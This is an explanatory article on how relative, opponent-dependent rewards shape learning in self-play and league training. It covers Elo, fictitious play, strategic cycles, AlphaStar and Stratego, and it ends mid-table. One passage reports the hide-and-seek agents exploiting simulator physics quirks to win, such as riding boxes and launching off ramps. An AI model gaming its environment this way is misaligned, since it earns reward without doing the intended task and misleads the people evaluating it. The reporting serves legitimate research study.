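# How relative and population-dependent reward signals shape what trained models learn

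## What a relative reward is and why it depends on the opponents

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called a reward, and a training algorithm makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. The program's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Often the reward is absolute, meaning that it scores an output by itself. The answer to a sum, for example, is right or wrong regardless of what anyone else answered. A relative reward depends on a comparison. A chess program earns a point for beating its opponent, and chatbot developers commonly reward the answer that a person or another model prefers to a second answer. The opponents or rival answers used in the comparison are called the pool. If the pool changes, the same behaviour can earn a different reward.

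In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders received +1 when all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. Before each game, the hiders had time to prepare while the seekers could not move, and neither team received a reward during this phase. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, so agents received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps or for building.

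At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million episodes (an episode is one game), the hiders began dragging boxes together into shelters and locking them in place. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers were pushing ramps against the shelters and climbing over the walls. Within another 10 million, the hiders learned to take the ramps to the edge of the play area beforehand and lock them there. The researchers thought the sequence would end there, but at around 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride the box across the arena to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before they built anything.

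Riding a box worked only because the simulator let an agent apply a force to itself even when it wasn't standing on the ground, and a box it was gripping moved with it. The agents exploited other quirks too. Some hiders used the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and some seekers ran a ramp at a wall at the right angle to launch themselves into the air. OpenAI notes in its account of the work that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways.

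These abuses exploit flaws in the simulator, and an agent with an absolute reward, such as one for reaching a marked spot, could have found them too. Competition affected when they became useful. Seekers had little reason to ride a box while ramps were freely available, and were rewarded for it only after the hiders had locked the ramps away. The sequence of stages also depended on the training setup. Baker and colleagues saw fewer stages when they varied the arena less from game to game, and with small training batches the agents never learned to lock the ramps within the allotted episodes.

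The reward was a poor measure of what the hide-and-seek agents had learned, because one team's gain is the other's loss. If both teams improve at the same pace, the average reward stays flat, as it would if neither had learned anything. OpenAI therefore gave the agents separate tests of skills such as handling objects. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than the comparison agents on many of these tests.

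### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

The hide-and-seek agents learned by self-play, in which the learner trains against a current or earlier copy of itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that whenever several agents learn together, the environment is non-stationary for each of them. An action that earned a reward earlier in training may earn nothing now that the other agents have changed.

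What counts as good play under such conditions? Game theory starts from the best response, the policy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. If $u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ is player $i$'s average payoff when it follows policy $\pi_i$ and everyone else follows $\pi_{-i}$, then

$$\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only its own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option with probability 1/3.

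Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, write it, summed over both players, as the "duality gap" of a two-player zero-sum game, one in which whatever one side wins the other loses:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(p,q) = \max_i\,(Aq)_i - \min_j\,(A^{\top}p)_j .$$

$A$ is the table of payoffs to the first player, and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities with which the two players choose their actions. The first term is the most that anyone could win against $q$, and the second is the lowest payoff to which an opponent could limit $p$. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $p$ and $q$ form a Nash equilibrium. If both players always choose rock, either could win 1 by switching to paper, so the gap is 2, or 1 per player. Later figures are per player.

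Exploitability does not depend on the pool, because it is defined by the worst opponent a policy could face, whether or not anyone has met that opponent. It therefore gives an absolute measure for a game with relative rewards. In a game the size of Go, nobody can compute the best response exactly, so researchers have to train or search for an opponent that beats the policy under test. Finding one shows that the policy is exploitable, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was too weak.

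### Ratings, and what one number cannot hold

Ratings are cheaper, because they need only the results of matches that took place. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor $i$ a positive score $s_i$ and predicts

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}.$$

The Elo system, which chess players have used for decades, is the same model on a logarithmic scale. With $s_i = 10^{r_i/400}$, where $r_i$ is the player's rating, the prediction becomes

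$$\hat{P}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}.$$

After each match the rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + K\,(S_{ij} - \hat{P}_{ij}),$$

where $S_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a draw, and $K$ sets the size of the step. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give 16 or 32 as the values of $K$ that recover Elo's original scheme. A player rated 1600 has a predicted 64% chance against one rated 1500. With $K = 32$, a win adds about 12 points and a loss takes away about 20.

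The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating changes no prediction, and the scale has no natural zero. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), a study of the board game Hex, sets the zero at the rating of a program that plays perfectly on small boards. This was possible only because such a program existed, and most games have no perfect player to use as an anchor.

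A harder problem is that a single rating per player assumes that players can be ranked from best to worst. Rock, paper and scissors each beat one opponent and lose to the other, so their Elo ratings are equal. Equal ratings correctly predict each player's average record, but they also predict a 50% chance of winning each match, even though paper always beats rock, rock always beats scissors and scissors always beats paper.

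Strategic cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, also occur outside children's games. Balduzzi and colleagues used match results for two versions of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and an older program called Zen. The first AlphaGo version beat the second in 70% of games, the second beat Zen in all of them, and Zen beat the first in 60%. The programs' Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Human preferences between answers can also form cycles.

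It is less clear how common strong cycles are. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) acknowledges cyclic behaviour in the video games Age of Empires II, StarCraft II and Dota 2, but emphasises in its subtitle that real-world games "are transitive, not additive". A game is transitive if a player who usually beats the stronger of two opponents also usually beats the weaker. Elo can still mispredict results in a transitive game. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Elo then predicts that A beats C about 69% of the time. If A actually wins 95% of those games, Elo has the players in the right order but underestimates A's advantage over C. So a poor Elo prediction does not by itself prove that a game has cycles.

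### The same policy in two pools

Even a perfectly recorded win rate depends on who is in the pool. Suppose a pool has four players, of whom two always choose rock, one always chooses paper and one always chooses scissors. Each plays every member of the pool, including itself, and a draw counts as half a win. Rock draws twice, loses to paper and beats scissors, so it scores 2 out of 4. Paper beats both rocks, draws with itself and loses to scissors, so it scores 2.5 out of 4. If a second scissors player replaces one of the rocks, the remaining rock player scores 2.5 and paper scores 1.5, although neither has changed how it plays.

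| Policy | Win rate with two rocks, one paper, one scissors | Win rate with one rock, one paper, two scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| Paper | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Scissors | 0.375 | 0.500 |

Paper goes from the best move to the worst only because the opponents changed. A training algorithm that reinforces whichever move wins most would have pushed a learner towards paper in the original pool and away from it in the new one.

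Elo ratings have the same defect. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the ratings settle when each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. In the pool with two rocks, that condition puts paper about 92 points above rock and scissors about 92 points below it. The formula then predicts that paper will beat scissors in 74% of their games, although it loses all of them. They conclude that anyone can inflate a player's rating by adding copies of an opponent it beats, and they warn in particular about training methods that use Elo ratings to decide which agents to keep.

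### Chasing the latest copy

The simplest form of self-play uses a pool of one, the learner's latest copy. Suppose the learner starts out always choosing rock.

1. The best response to rock is paper. The new policy wins every game against its predecessor.
2. The best response to paper is scissors, which again wins every game.
3. The best response to scissors is rock, and it too wins every game.

The learner completely beats its latest copy at each of the three steps, but ends up back where it began. The rock it plays at step 3 loses to the paper it played at step 1. Its exploitability stays at 1 throughout, even though the training record shows only wins.

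In fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown introduced in 1951, each player gives the best response to the average of all its opponent's past moves, whereas the simple method looks only at the last move. Suppose both players begin with rock and, when two options are equally good, stay with the one they are playing. They play rock once, then paper for three rounds, until the history contains enough paper to make scissors the better response. They then play scissors for six rounds, rock for nine and paper for twelve.

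| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 19 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 0.21 |
| 31 | 10 | 15 | 6 | 0.16 |

The last column shows how much the best response would win per game against the average. After 31 rounds that response is scissors, which beats the 15 papers and loses to the 10 rocks, for a net gain of 5 over 31 games. The runs get longer, but the history grows faster, so each run shifts the average less than the one before. After $n$ runs the number of rounds is $t = 1 + 3n(n-1)/2$ and the exploitability is $n/t$, which shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$.

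Play still cycles through rock, paper and scissors. The newest choice is always a pure strategy, so an opponent who knew it would win every time. Only the average of the choices so far approaches equilibrium, so anyone who wants to use the result has to play that average instead of the latest policy, for instance by drawing at random from the past policies.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages in fictitious play converge to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that exploitability always falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$, up to a constant. Wang (2025) refuted this in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* with a game of ten actions per player in which exploitability falls only as $t^{-1/3}$. No ties occur in that game after the opening move, so tie-breaking doesn't explain the slow rate. In November 2026,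 Abernethy and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that for every whole number $k \geq 2$, some game has the rate $t^{-1/k}$. Their game for $k = 8$ has 76 actions per player, and halving the exploitability in it eventually takes about 256 times as many rounds. Fictitious play therefore converges in some games too slowly for any practical amount of training to be enough.

*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) reports the same cycle as this arithmetic in small neural networks. The networks were trained on a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors in which the player remembers the last three rounds. The researchers saved 100 versions of each policy during training and played them all against one another. When a policy trained against its latest copy, nearly all its saved versions alternated between winning and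 losing against versions from other stages. A policy that met opponents from only the later half of its history beat those opponents but lost to the ones just outside that window. With opponents from the full history, each version beat most of its predecessors. Another variant drew on the full history but gave more weight to recent versions, and it also cycled. The match tables come from a single run of each method, which Hernandez and colleagues describe as representative, so the pattern is better supported than any particular win rate. Keeping old opponents in the pool has become a common precaution, and DeepMind took it furthest in StarCraft II, with a league of past and specialised opponents.

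### Transitive and cyclic games

Training against the latest copy has nonetheless produced superhuman chess and Go programs. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give an account of when it should work. They let $\phi(v,w)$ stand for how well agent $v$ does against agent $w$, positive for a win and negative for a loss. They call a game transitive if each agent has a rating $f$ such that

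$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

This definition is stricter than the everyday sense of the word, since it fixes the margins as well as the order. In such a game, the same policy is best against every opponent, because any change that improves the result against one opponent improves it against all of them.

The opponent still affects how fast a program learns. In the Elo model, the win probability follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest when the two sides are equal and nearly flat when one is far ahead. The slope is proportional to $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 for a player who already wins 99% of the time. The same small gain in skill therefore changes the second player's results about 25 times less, and the learning signal nearly vanishes against a much weaker opponent. Self-play avoids this problem because a copy of the learner is always evenly matched and improves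 along with it, so there is still something to learn. Nobody has to work out a series of ever harder exercises. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments, agents trained by self-play learned to build shelters, while agents rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar situations moved objects about with no apparent direction.

The cyclic game is the other extreme. Each agent's results average to zero over all possible opponents, so its gains against some are offset by equal losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game of this general kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely one or the other. For a given game, the important quantity is the size of the cyclic part among the policies that training visits, which has to be measured because the theorem doesn't determine it.

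Their example of a purely cyclic game is the disc game. Each agent is a point in a flat disc, with coordinates $(v_1, v_2)$, and

$$\phi(v,w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1 .$$

The payoff to $v$ against $w$ is the distance of $v$ from the centre, times the distance of $w$ from the centre, times the sine of the anticlockwise angle from $v$ to $w$. An agent therefore beats every opponent less than half a turn ahead of it anticlockwise and loses to every opponent less than half a turn behind. With paper at 0 degrees, rock at 120 and scissors at 240, the formula reproduces rock-paper-scissors. The point at the centre draws with everyone and is the equilibrium.

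When an agent away from the centre improves by small steps against its latest copy, the direction that raises $\phi$ fastest is clockwise, at right angles to the line from the centre. Each step beats the previous position, so the agent keeps getting better by the only measure available in training, while in fact it is travelling round the disc. Because each step is a short straight line, it also moves the agent slightly outward, until it reaches the rim. The worst loss an agent can suffer grows with its distance from the centre, so after a full circuit of successful steps the agent is more exploitable than when it started.

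Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three rival methods, one of them close to fictitious play, on two games of dividing limited resources, both with strong cycles. The final agent from self-play did worse than the populations the rivals produced, but this compared a single agent with a group. When the researchers counted every agent self-play had produced during training, it still came last in one game but slightly outdid two of the three rivals in the other. In that second game, at least, much of self-play's weakness came from discarding its earlier agents.

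### A moving target, cycling, and fitting the opponents at hand

Relative rewards have at least three problems with different causes and tests, though people often describe them as one.

The mildest effect of a relative reward is a moving target, meaning that a fixed policy's reward changes as its opponents learn. One can test for this by freezing a policy, letting the rest of the pool keep learning, and checking whether the frozen policy's reward changes. A chess player of constant strength wins fewer games as the rest of the club improves, though the ranking from best to worst stays clear. In hide-and-seek, hiders who built a shelter but left ramps loose nearby were rewarded only until the seekers learned to climb. These changes don't mean that learning has gone wrong, and the same process supplies the stream of new tasks.

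Cycling occurs when training fails to accumulate progress, so that the newest policy loses to one that its ancestors had already beaten. It can happen only where the game has a cyclic part, and researchers can detect it by saving old versions and playing them against the new one, as Hernandez and colleagues did. A sequence of changing strategies is not enough to show cycling. Hiders who lock both ramps and boxes, for example, would presumably also hold off the seekers of earlier stages, in which case the six stages of hide-and-seek were cumulative progress.

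A policy can also overfit to its training opponents, learning what beats the members of the pool but little that works against others. This can happen even with a single opponent that never changes, so it requires neither a moving target nor a cycle. Testing the policy against opponents from outside the pool can reveal this.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, ran into the last two of these in Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. They used a language model to write and revise the programs, and kept the ones that fought best. When they evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones, the evolved programs between them beat or tied 96.3% of the human programs. But each had learned to fight its own training opponent, and a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of the human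 programs on average.

In a further experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved programs over many rounds, each new one against earlier champions. Runs with up to ten past champions as opponents produced 77% fewer three-way cycles than runs with only the last champion. A longer history of opponents also put more programs in memory at once, so more crowded battles may explain some of the drop. At every history length, including one, the average program improved steadily over the rounds against human-written programs it had not faced before. Even the runs with the most cycles improved, so a count of cycles cannot by itself show whether training has stalled.

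## StarCraft II: training against a league of past and specialised opponents

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build bases, raise armies and try to destroy each other. Each player commands one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg) with different units, and sees enemies only near their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. Armies often counter one another as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program's record depends heavily on which opponents it plays.

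*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) describes AlphaStar, the best-known test of whether the choice of training opponents changes what a program learns. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games. It then trained against other agents, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. DeepMind had already found that fictitious self-play, which draws opponents from all of the learner's past versions, did not produce strong agents in this game.

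### Main agents and exploiters

In *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind trained a "league" of agents in which only some had to become good all-round players. The paper compares this to practising with friends, where a useful partner may repeat one attack until the player learns to stop it, even if that attack would fail against everyone else. For each race, the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, twelve agents in all. DeepMind periodically added a frozen copy of each agent to the pool of players, which held almost 900 after 44 days.

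| Agent | Opponents | When a copy joins the pool | Reset to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | At fixed intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or at times their older versions if it is losing too often | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or time runs out | Every time |
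| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in the pool in over 70% of games, or time runs out | One time in four |

Resetting an exploiter returns it to the policy that imitates humans, and from there it may find a different attack. Vinyals and colleagues wanted variety from the exploiters and accepted that their strategies might be easy to beat. The main agents never reset, because they had to accumulate counters to every attack the exploiters found.

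All twelve agents received the same reward for winning, but they learned different things. The exploiters moved quickly through different combinations of units, while the main agents changed more slowly. Besides facing different opponents from the exploiters, the main agents also earned rewards for following human strategies.

### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Ordinary fictitious self-play picks past opponents with equal probability, which wastes many games on players that the learner already beats almost every time. AlphaStar used a variant called prioritised fictitious self-play. A learner $A$ meets a frozen opponent $B$ from the candidate set $\mathcal{C}$ with probability

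$$\frac{f(P[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f(P[A \text{ beats } C])} .$$

The function $f$ turns the learner's win rate $x$ against an opponent into a weight. The default is $f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p$, which gives the most weight to the opponents that beat the learner most often, and increasingly so as $p$ grows. The alternative, $f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$, gives the most weight to opponents about as strong as the learner. Suppose the pool has three players, and the learner beats them in 95%, 50% and 5% of games.

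| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Share of games, equal probability | Share with $f_{\text{hard}}$, $p = 2$ | Share with $f_{\text{var}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 50% | 33% | 22% | 72% |
| 5% | 33% | 78% | 14% |

When all opponents are equally likely to be chosen, the learner maximises its average win rate, which a rare but highly effective counter-strategy hardly affects. In a pool of 900 players, losing every game to one of them lowers the average by about a tenth of a percentage point. Under $f_{\text{hard}}$, the learner would play many of its games against that one player until it learned to win them, so it comes closer to maximising its lowest win rate against any single opponent.

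However, a beginner learns little from losing every game, so main exploiters and struggling main agents used $f_{\text{var}}$, which has the same shape as the slope of the Elo curve.

### What the choice of opponents changed

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each component in smaller experiments, which used one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and at most ten billion training steps. They computed Elo ratings from games against a fixed set of test agents. Some of these agents followed hand-picked strategies, and 40 were produced early in the full league.

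They also compared whole leagues by relative population performance, which is how often one league's least exploitable mixture of agents beats the other's.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Both measures rose with each addition, which is good evidence that specialised opponents helped. The Elo column better reflects what the main agents learned, because a league can score well on the other measure by using its exploiters. The Elo gain may still somewhat overstate the improvement, since 20 of the test agents were league exploiters and only the agents in the last row had trained against opponents of that kind.

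A second set of experiments left out the exploiters and varied only how the main agents chose opponents. The researchers also measured forgetting in these experiments by taking each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaging it over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest copy (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions, equal probability | 1,143 | about 70% |
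| All past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | about 70% |
| Half latest copy, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

The agent trained by plain self-play was rated only 21 Elo points below the agent trained on the best mixture, so it would be expected to lose only slightly more than half of their games. But the self-play agent typically lost more than half its games against at least one of its own ancestors, whereas the mixture agent won at least 71% of its games against every one of its ancestors.

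The Elo ratings did not show this forgetting because they came from games against the test agents, not against the agent's own past versions. The score against past versions would be just as misleading by itself, because an agent that never changed would win half of those games and so outscore self-play despite learning nothing. Agents that trained only against past versions forgot little but were much weaker after the same number of steps. Mixing the two methods combined the fast learning of self-play with a memory for old opponents.

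In the full league's match records, Vinyals and colleagues also counted about 3,000,000 cycles of three players that included at least one exploiter, with each player beating the next at least 70% of the time. They found only about 200 such cycles among main agents alone. New main agents consistently beat the old ones, so the main agents' progress was close to transitive even though the full league's results were not. We can't infer from these counts how cyclic StarCraft itself is, because the exploiters were trained to be specialists, and specialists readily form cycles.

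### The part played by human games

AlphaStar depended on human data at every stage, which makes it hard to say how much the league contributed. Each agent started from the imitation policy. During reinforcement learning, a regularisation term penalised differences between the agent's action probabilities and that policy's. The main agents also received extra rewards for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order of the player's first 20 buildings and units. These extra rewards are absolute, because they measure closeness to a human example regardless of what the opponent does.

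The researchers added these ingredients one at a time, again without exploiters.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for departing from it | 1,400 |
| With rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data rated below the game's own "Very Easy" computer opponent, which rated 418. Training by competition after imitation raised the agent's rating by only 84 points. Adding a penalty that kept the agent close to human play raised it by another 380. Adding both kinds of exploiter to the league raised the rating by 284 points.

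DeepMind's explanation is that some strategies are easier to improve than others. An agent that knows how to fight with ground units does worse when it first tries aircraft, so it drops aircraft before it learns to use them well. Its copies then drop them too, and no agent in the pool practises against them. Human data kept agents using such strategies. The league and the human games thus had overlapping effects. The experiments with exploiters all used human data, so they can't show what a league would achieve without it.

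### How large the pool has to be

Chess and Go programs became superhuman by playing their latest copy, while AlphaStar trained against hundreds of opponents. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, offer an account of when a large pool is necessary. They picture a game's strategies arranged vertically by strength, with the width at each height showing how much cycling there is among strategies of that strength. The shape is a spinning top, narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, because there are few ways to play almost perfectly or to lose to everyone, but many ways to be mediocre.

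In a simplified version, the strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and all cycles lie within a layer. Suppose one layer holds rock, paper and scissors, and the layer above holds a single strategy that beats all three. A learner that has to beat only its latest copy can stay in the lower layer forever. A learner that has to beat both rock and paper must move to the higher layer, because rock loses to paper, paper only draws with itself, and scissors loses to rock.

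Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general form of this argument. If each new strategy must beat everyone in the pool, it can never come from a layer below the pool's best member. New strategies can stay in the same layer for only a limited number of steps before the pool covers too much of it. Progress is therefore certain if the pool is at least as large as the largest layer still to be crossed. In a transitive game, every layer holds one strategy, so a pool of one is enough. A good starting policy also reduces the number of opponents needed, because the learner starts in a higher layer, where there are fewer strategies. On this account, imitating humans reduced the size of the pool AlphaStar needed.

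The theorem is hard to apply directly because working out the width of a layer requires searching the entire game, and real games don't divide neatly into layers. To test the idea, the researchers tabulated match results among roughly 1,000 ready-made agents for each of several small games, such as Connect Four and Go on a tiny board. They started with a pool of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest available agent that beat the pool on average. Small pools went round in cycles, but pools above a critical size reached the strongest agent in almost every experiment. In the disc game, which is purely cyclic, no pool size helped.

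This procedure selected agents from a table without training any, so it is better evidence for the geometry than for how a neural network will learn. The StarCraft data are even weaker evidence about the game because they came from AlphaStar's own league. Every later agent in that league had trained to beat the earliest ones, which makes the earliest agents look unusually bad. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that they observed the geometry of AlphaStar's training, which is not necessarily that of StarCraft.

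Human chess games provide a more independent check. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) used over one billion online games and found the most cycles among players rated about 1300 to 1700. They repeated the pool experiment on these data, and it converged with pools of 50 or more.

However, the data are consistent with the spinning top but don't establish it. Each "strategy" in their analysis was a band of ratings that combined many people with different styles. Where two bands had no recorded games, the researchers filled the gap with the Elo prediction, which cannot produce a cycle. The top is widest where most players are, and gaps are most likely at its ends, where players are few, so the method may account for some of the shape.

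### A league that stayed narrow

Having several kinds of agent in a league does not guarantee varied opponents. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues at Tencent (2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's method for Zerg-against-Zerg games on one map, with one main agent and four exploiters. Their system generated games about 1/73 as fast as AlphaStar's and processed training data about 1/30 as fast. The agents kept getting stronger, but in several repeated runs the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, the Zergling Rush or the Roach Push. The whole league used only a small range of units.

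Han and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the resets. They calculate that AlphaStar's main exploiters had about a day between resets, which at DeepMind's scale was long enough to improve from the imitation policy until they threatened the main agent. Tencent's system would have needed more than ten days for the same amount of practice. With shorter periods between resets, the exploiters remained weak and fell further behind as the main agent improved.

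To fix this, they gave the exploiters better starting points. They trained six extra imitation policies, each on human games that featured a particular unit or tactic, and let some exploiters continue from an earlier exploiter that was slightly weaker than the main agent. In week-long comparisons, these changes produced clearly stronger main agents, although the league as a whole scored only slightly better. The changes also led to a wider range of units, and this variety again came largely from human examples.

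More computing power may not fully solve the problem. Han and colleagues examined AlphaStar's published games against people and found that its Zerg agent used only four types of unit in all its matches against other Zerg players.

### Results against people, and repeated play

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online service, using anonymous accounts against players who had opted in to the experiment. The final agents reached Grandmaster, the highest of seven leagues, with all three races, and were rated above 99.8% of ranked players. The policy trained only by imitation was rated above 84%.

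These results show that AlphaStar could beat strong players who didn't know what they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues point out that such games do not directly measure how well it would hold up against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses. They had tried to estimate its robustness in other ways. As training went on, AlphaStar did better against test agents with hand-picked strategies that it had not trained on, and the main exploiters became less successful.

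Huang, Wu and colleagues give reasons to doubt that reassurance in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023). In DeepMind's published games, Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with the cannon rush, an early attack in which a Protoss player builds cannons next to the enemy base. DeepMind had used a cannon rush as one of the strategies for its test agents. Huang and colleagues attribute the losses partly to poor scouting, as AlphaStar rarely sent units to see what its opponent was building. This weakness in handling hidden information may have little to do with how the league chose AlphaStar's opponents.

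Huang and colleagues also rebuilt AlphaStar's league and, like DeepMind, found that its exploiters became less successful against the main agents over time. Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind took the decline as a sign that the main agents were getting stronger, but the exploiters might instead have become worse at finding the remaining weaknesses. To find out, Huang and colleagues directed most exploiters towards particular strategies, including ones the main agent had barely explored, and rewarded agents for useful scouting. Exploiters trained this way remained evenly matched with the main agent.

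After ten days of training, the researchers played the main agent from each method against every agent in both leagues. The rebuilt AlphaStar's agent won 70.2% of its games on average but only 1% against its toughest opponent. The new method's agent won 84.1% on average and 44% against its toughest opponent. The rebuilt version had far less training than DeepMind's original, so the 1% is not an estimate for the original. But the result does show that an agent can have a good average win rate and still lose almost every game to one opponent, and that exploiters' declining success against a main agent is poor evidence that it has no weaknesses.

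Huang and colleagues then tested their final agent, after 50 days of training, against opponents who could study it, which the Battle.net games had not done. Three professionals each played 20 games against it and could watch replays between games. The agent led each of them early on, but its win rate fell as they learned its habits, and the series ended 10–10, 10–10 and 12–8 in its favour. The researchers conclude that nobody found a strategy that beat it consistently. But the two professionals who drew had been behind, so they must have won more than half of their later games.

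## Stratego and other hidden-information games: stable self-play without a league

AlphaStar's designers kept hundreds of past players in the pool so that new agents would not forget how to beat them. Other researchers train an agent only against its latest copy and change the learning rule so that training doesn't cycle through the same strategies. Much of this work concerns games with hidden information, in which one player knows something the other does not. Rock-paper-scissors counts as one, because neither player sees the other's choice in time to respond.

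A larger example is Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, one of them a flag, and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players can see the positions of enemy pieces but not their identities. When two pieces meet in battle, both are revealed and the higher rank usually wins.

### Why good play has to be random

In chess, the strength of a move doesn't depend on how often a player makes it in that position. When information is hidden, a decision's value also depends on what the player would have done with other hidden pieces, as Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Suppose a Stratego player advances a weak piece as though it were a strong one. The bluff works if the player rarely bluffs, because the opponent should then retreat, but it fails if the player bluffs all the time, because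 the opponent should then attack.

Good play therefore means bluffing at random, at the right rate. At that rate, bluffing and not bluffing earn the same average reward, so the reward does not keep the learner there. Once the rate drifts, the opponent's best response changes, and then so does the learner's.

Some learning methods always pick the action with the highest estimated value, so they cannot represent a random policy. Policy gradient methods can represent one because they adjust the probability of each action according to how well it did. But Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that policy gradient methods generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in plain self-play.

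### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, proposed a remedy called magnetic mirror descent. At each step, the learner replaces its policy $\pi_t$ with

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[q_t(a)] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

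The first term is the expected value of the new policy, where $q_t(a)$ is the current value of action $a$ against the opponent. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The second term pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy $\rho$, called the magnet, with strength $\alpha$. The magnet is often the policy that chooses every action with equal probability. The last term penalises distance from the current policy, so a small $\eta$ means small steps.

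For a game with a handful of actions, the solution is a simple formula:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \left[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and trains against a copy of itself. The average payoff $q$ is then 0 for rock, 0.25 for paper and −0.25 for scissors. With $\eta = 1$ and no pull toward a magnet, the update multiplies each probability by $e^{q}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\alpha = 1$ and an equal-probability magnet, it also takes the square root of each product before rescaling, which brings the probabilities closer together.

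| Updates | Rock / paper / scissors, no pull | Exploitability | Rock / paper / scissors, with pull | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 25 / 25% | 0.25 | 50 / 25 / 25% | 0.25 |
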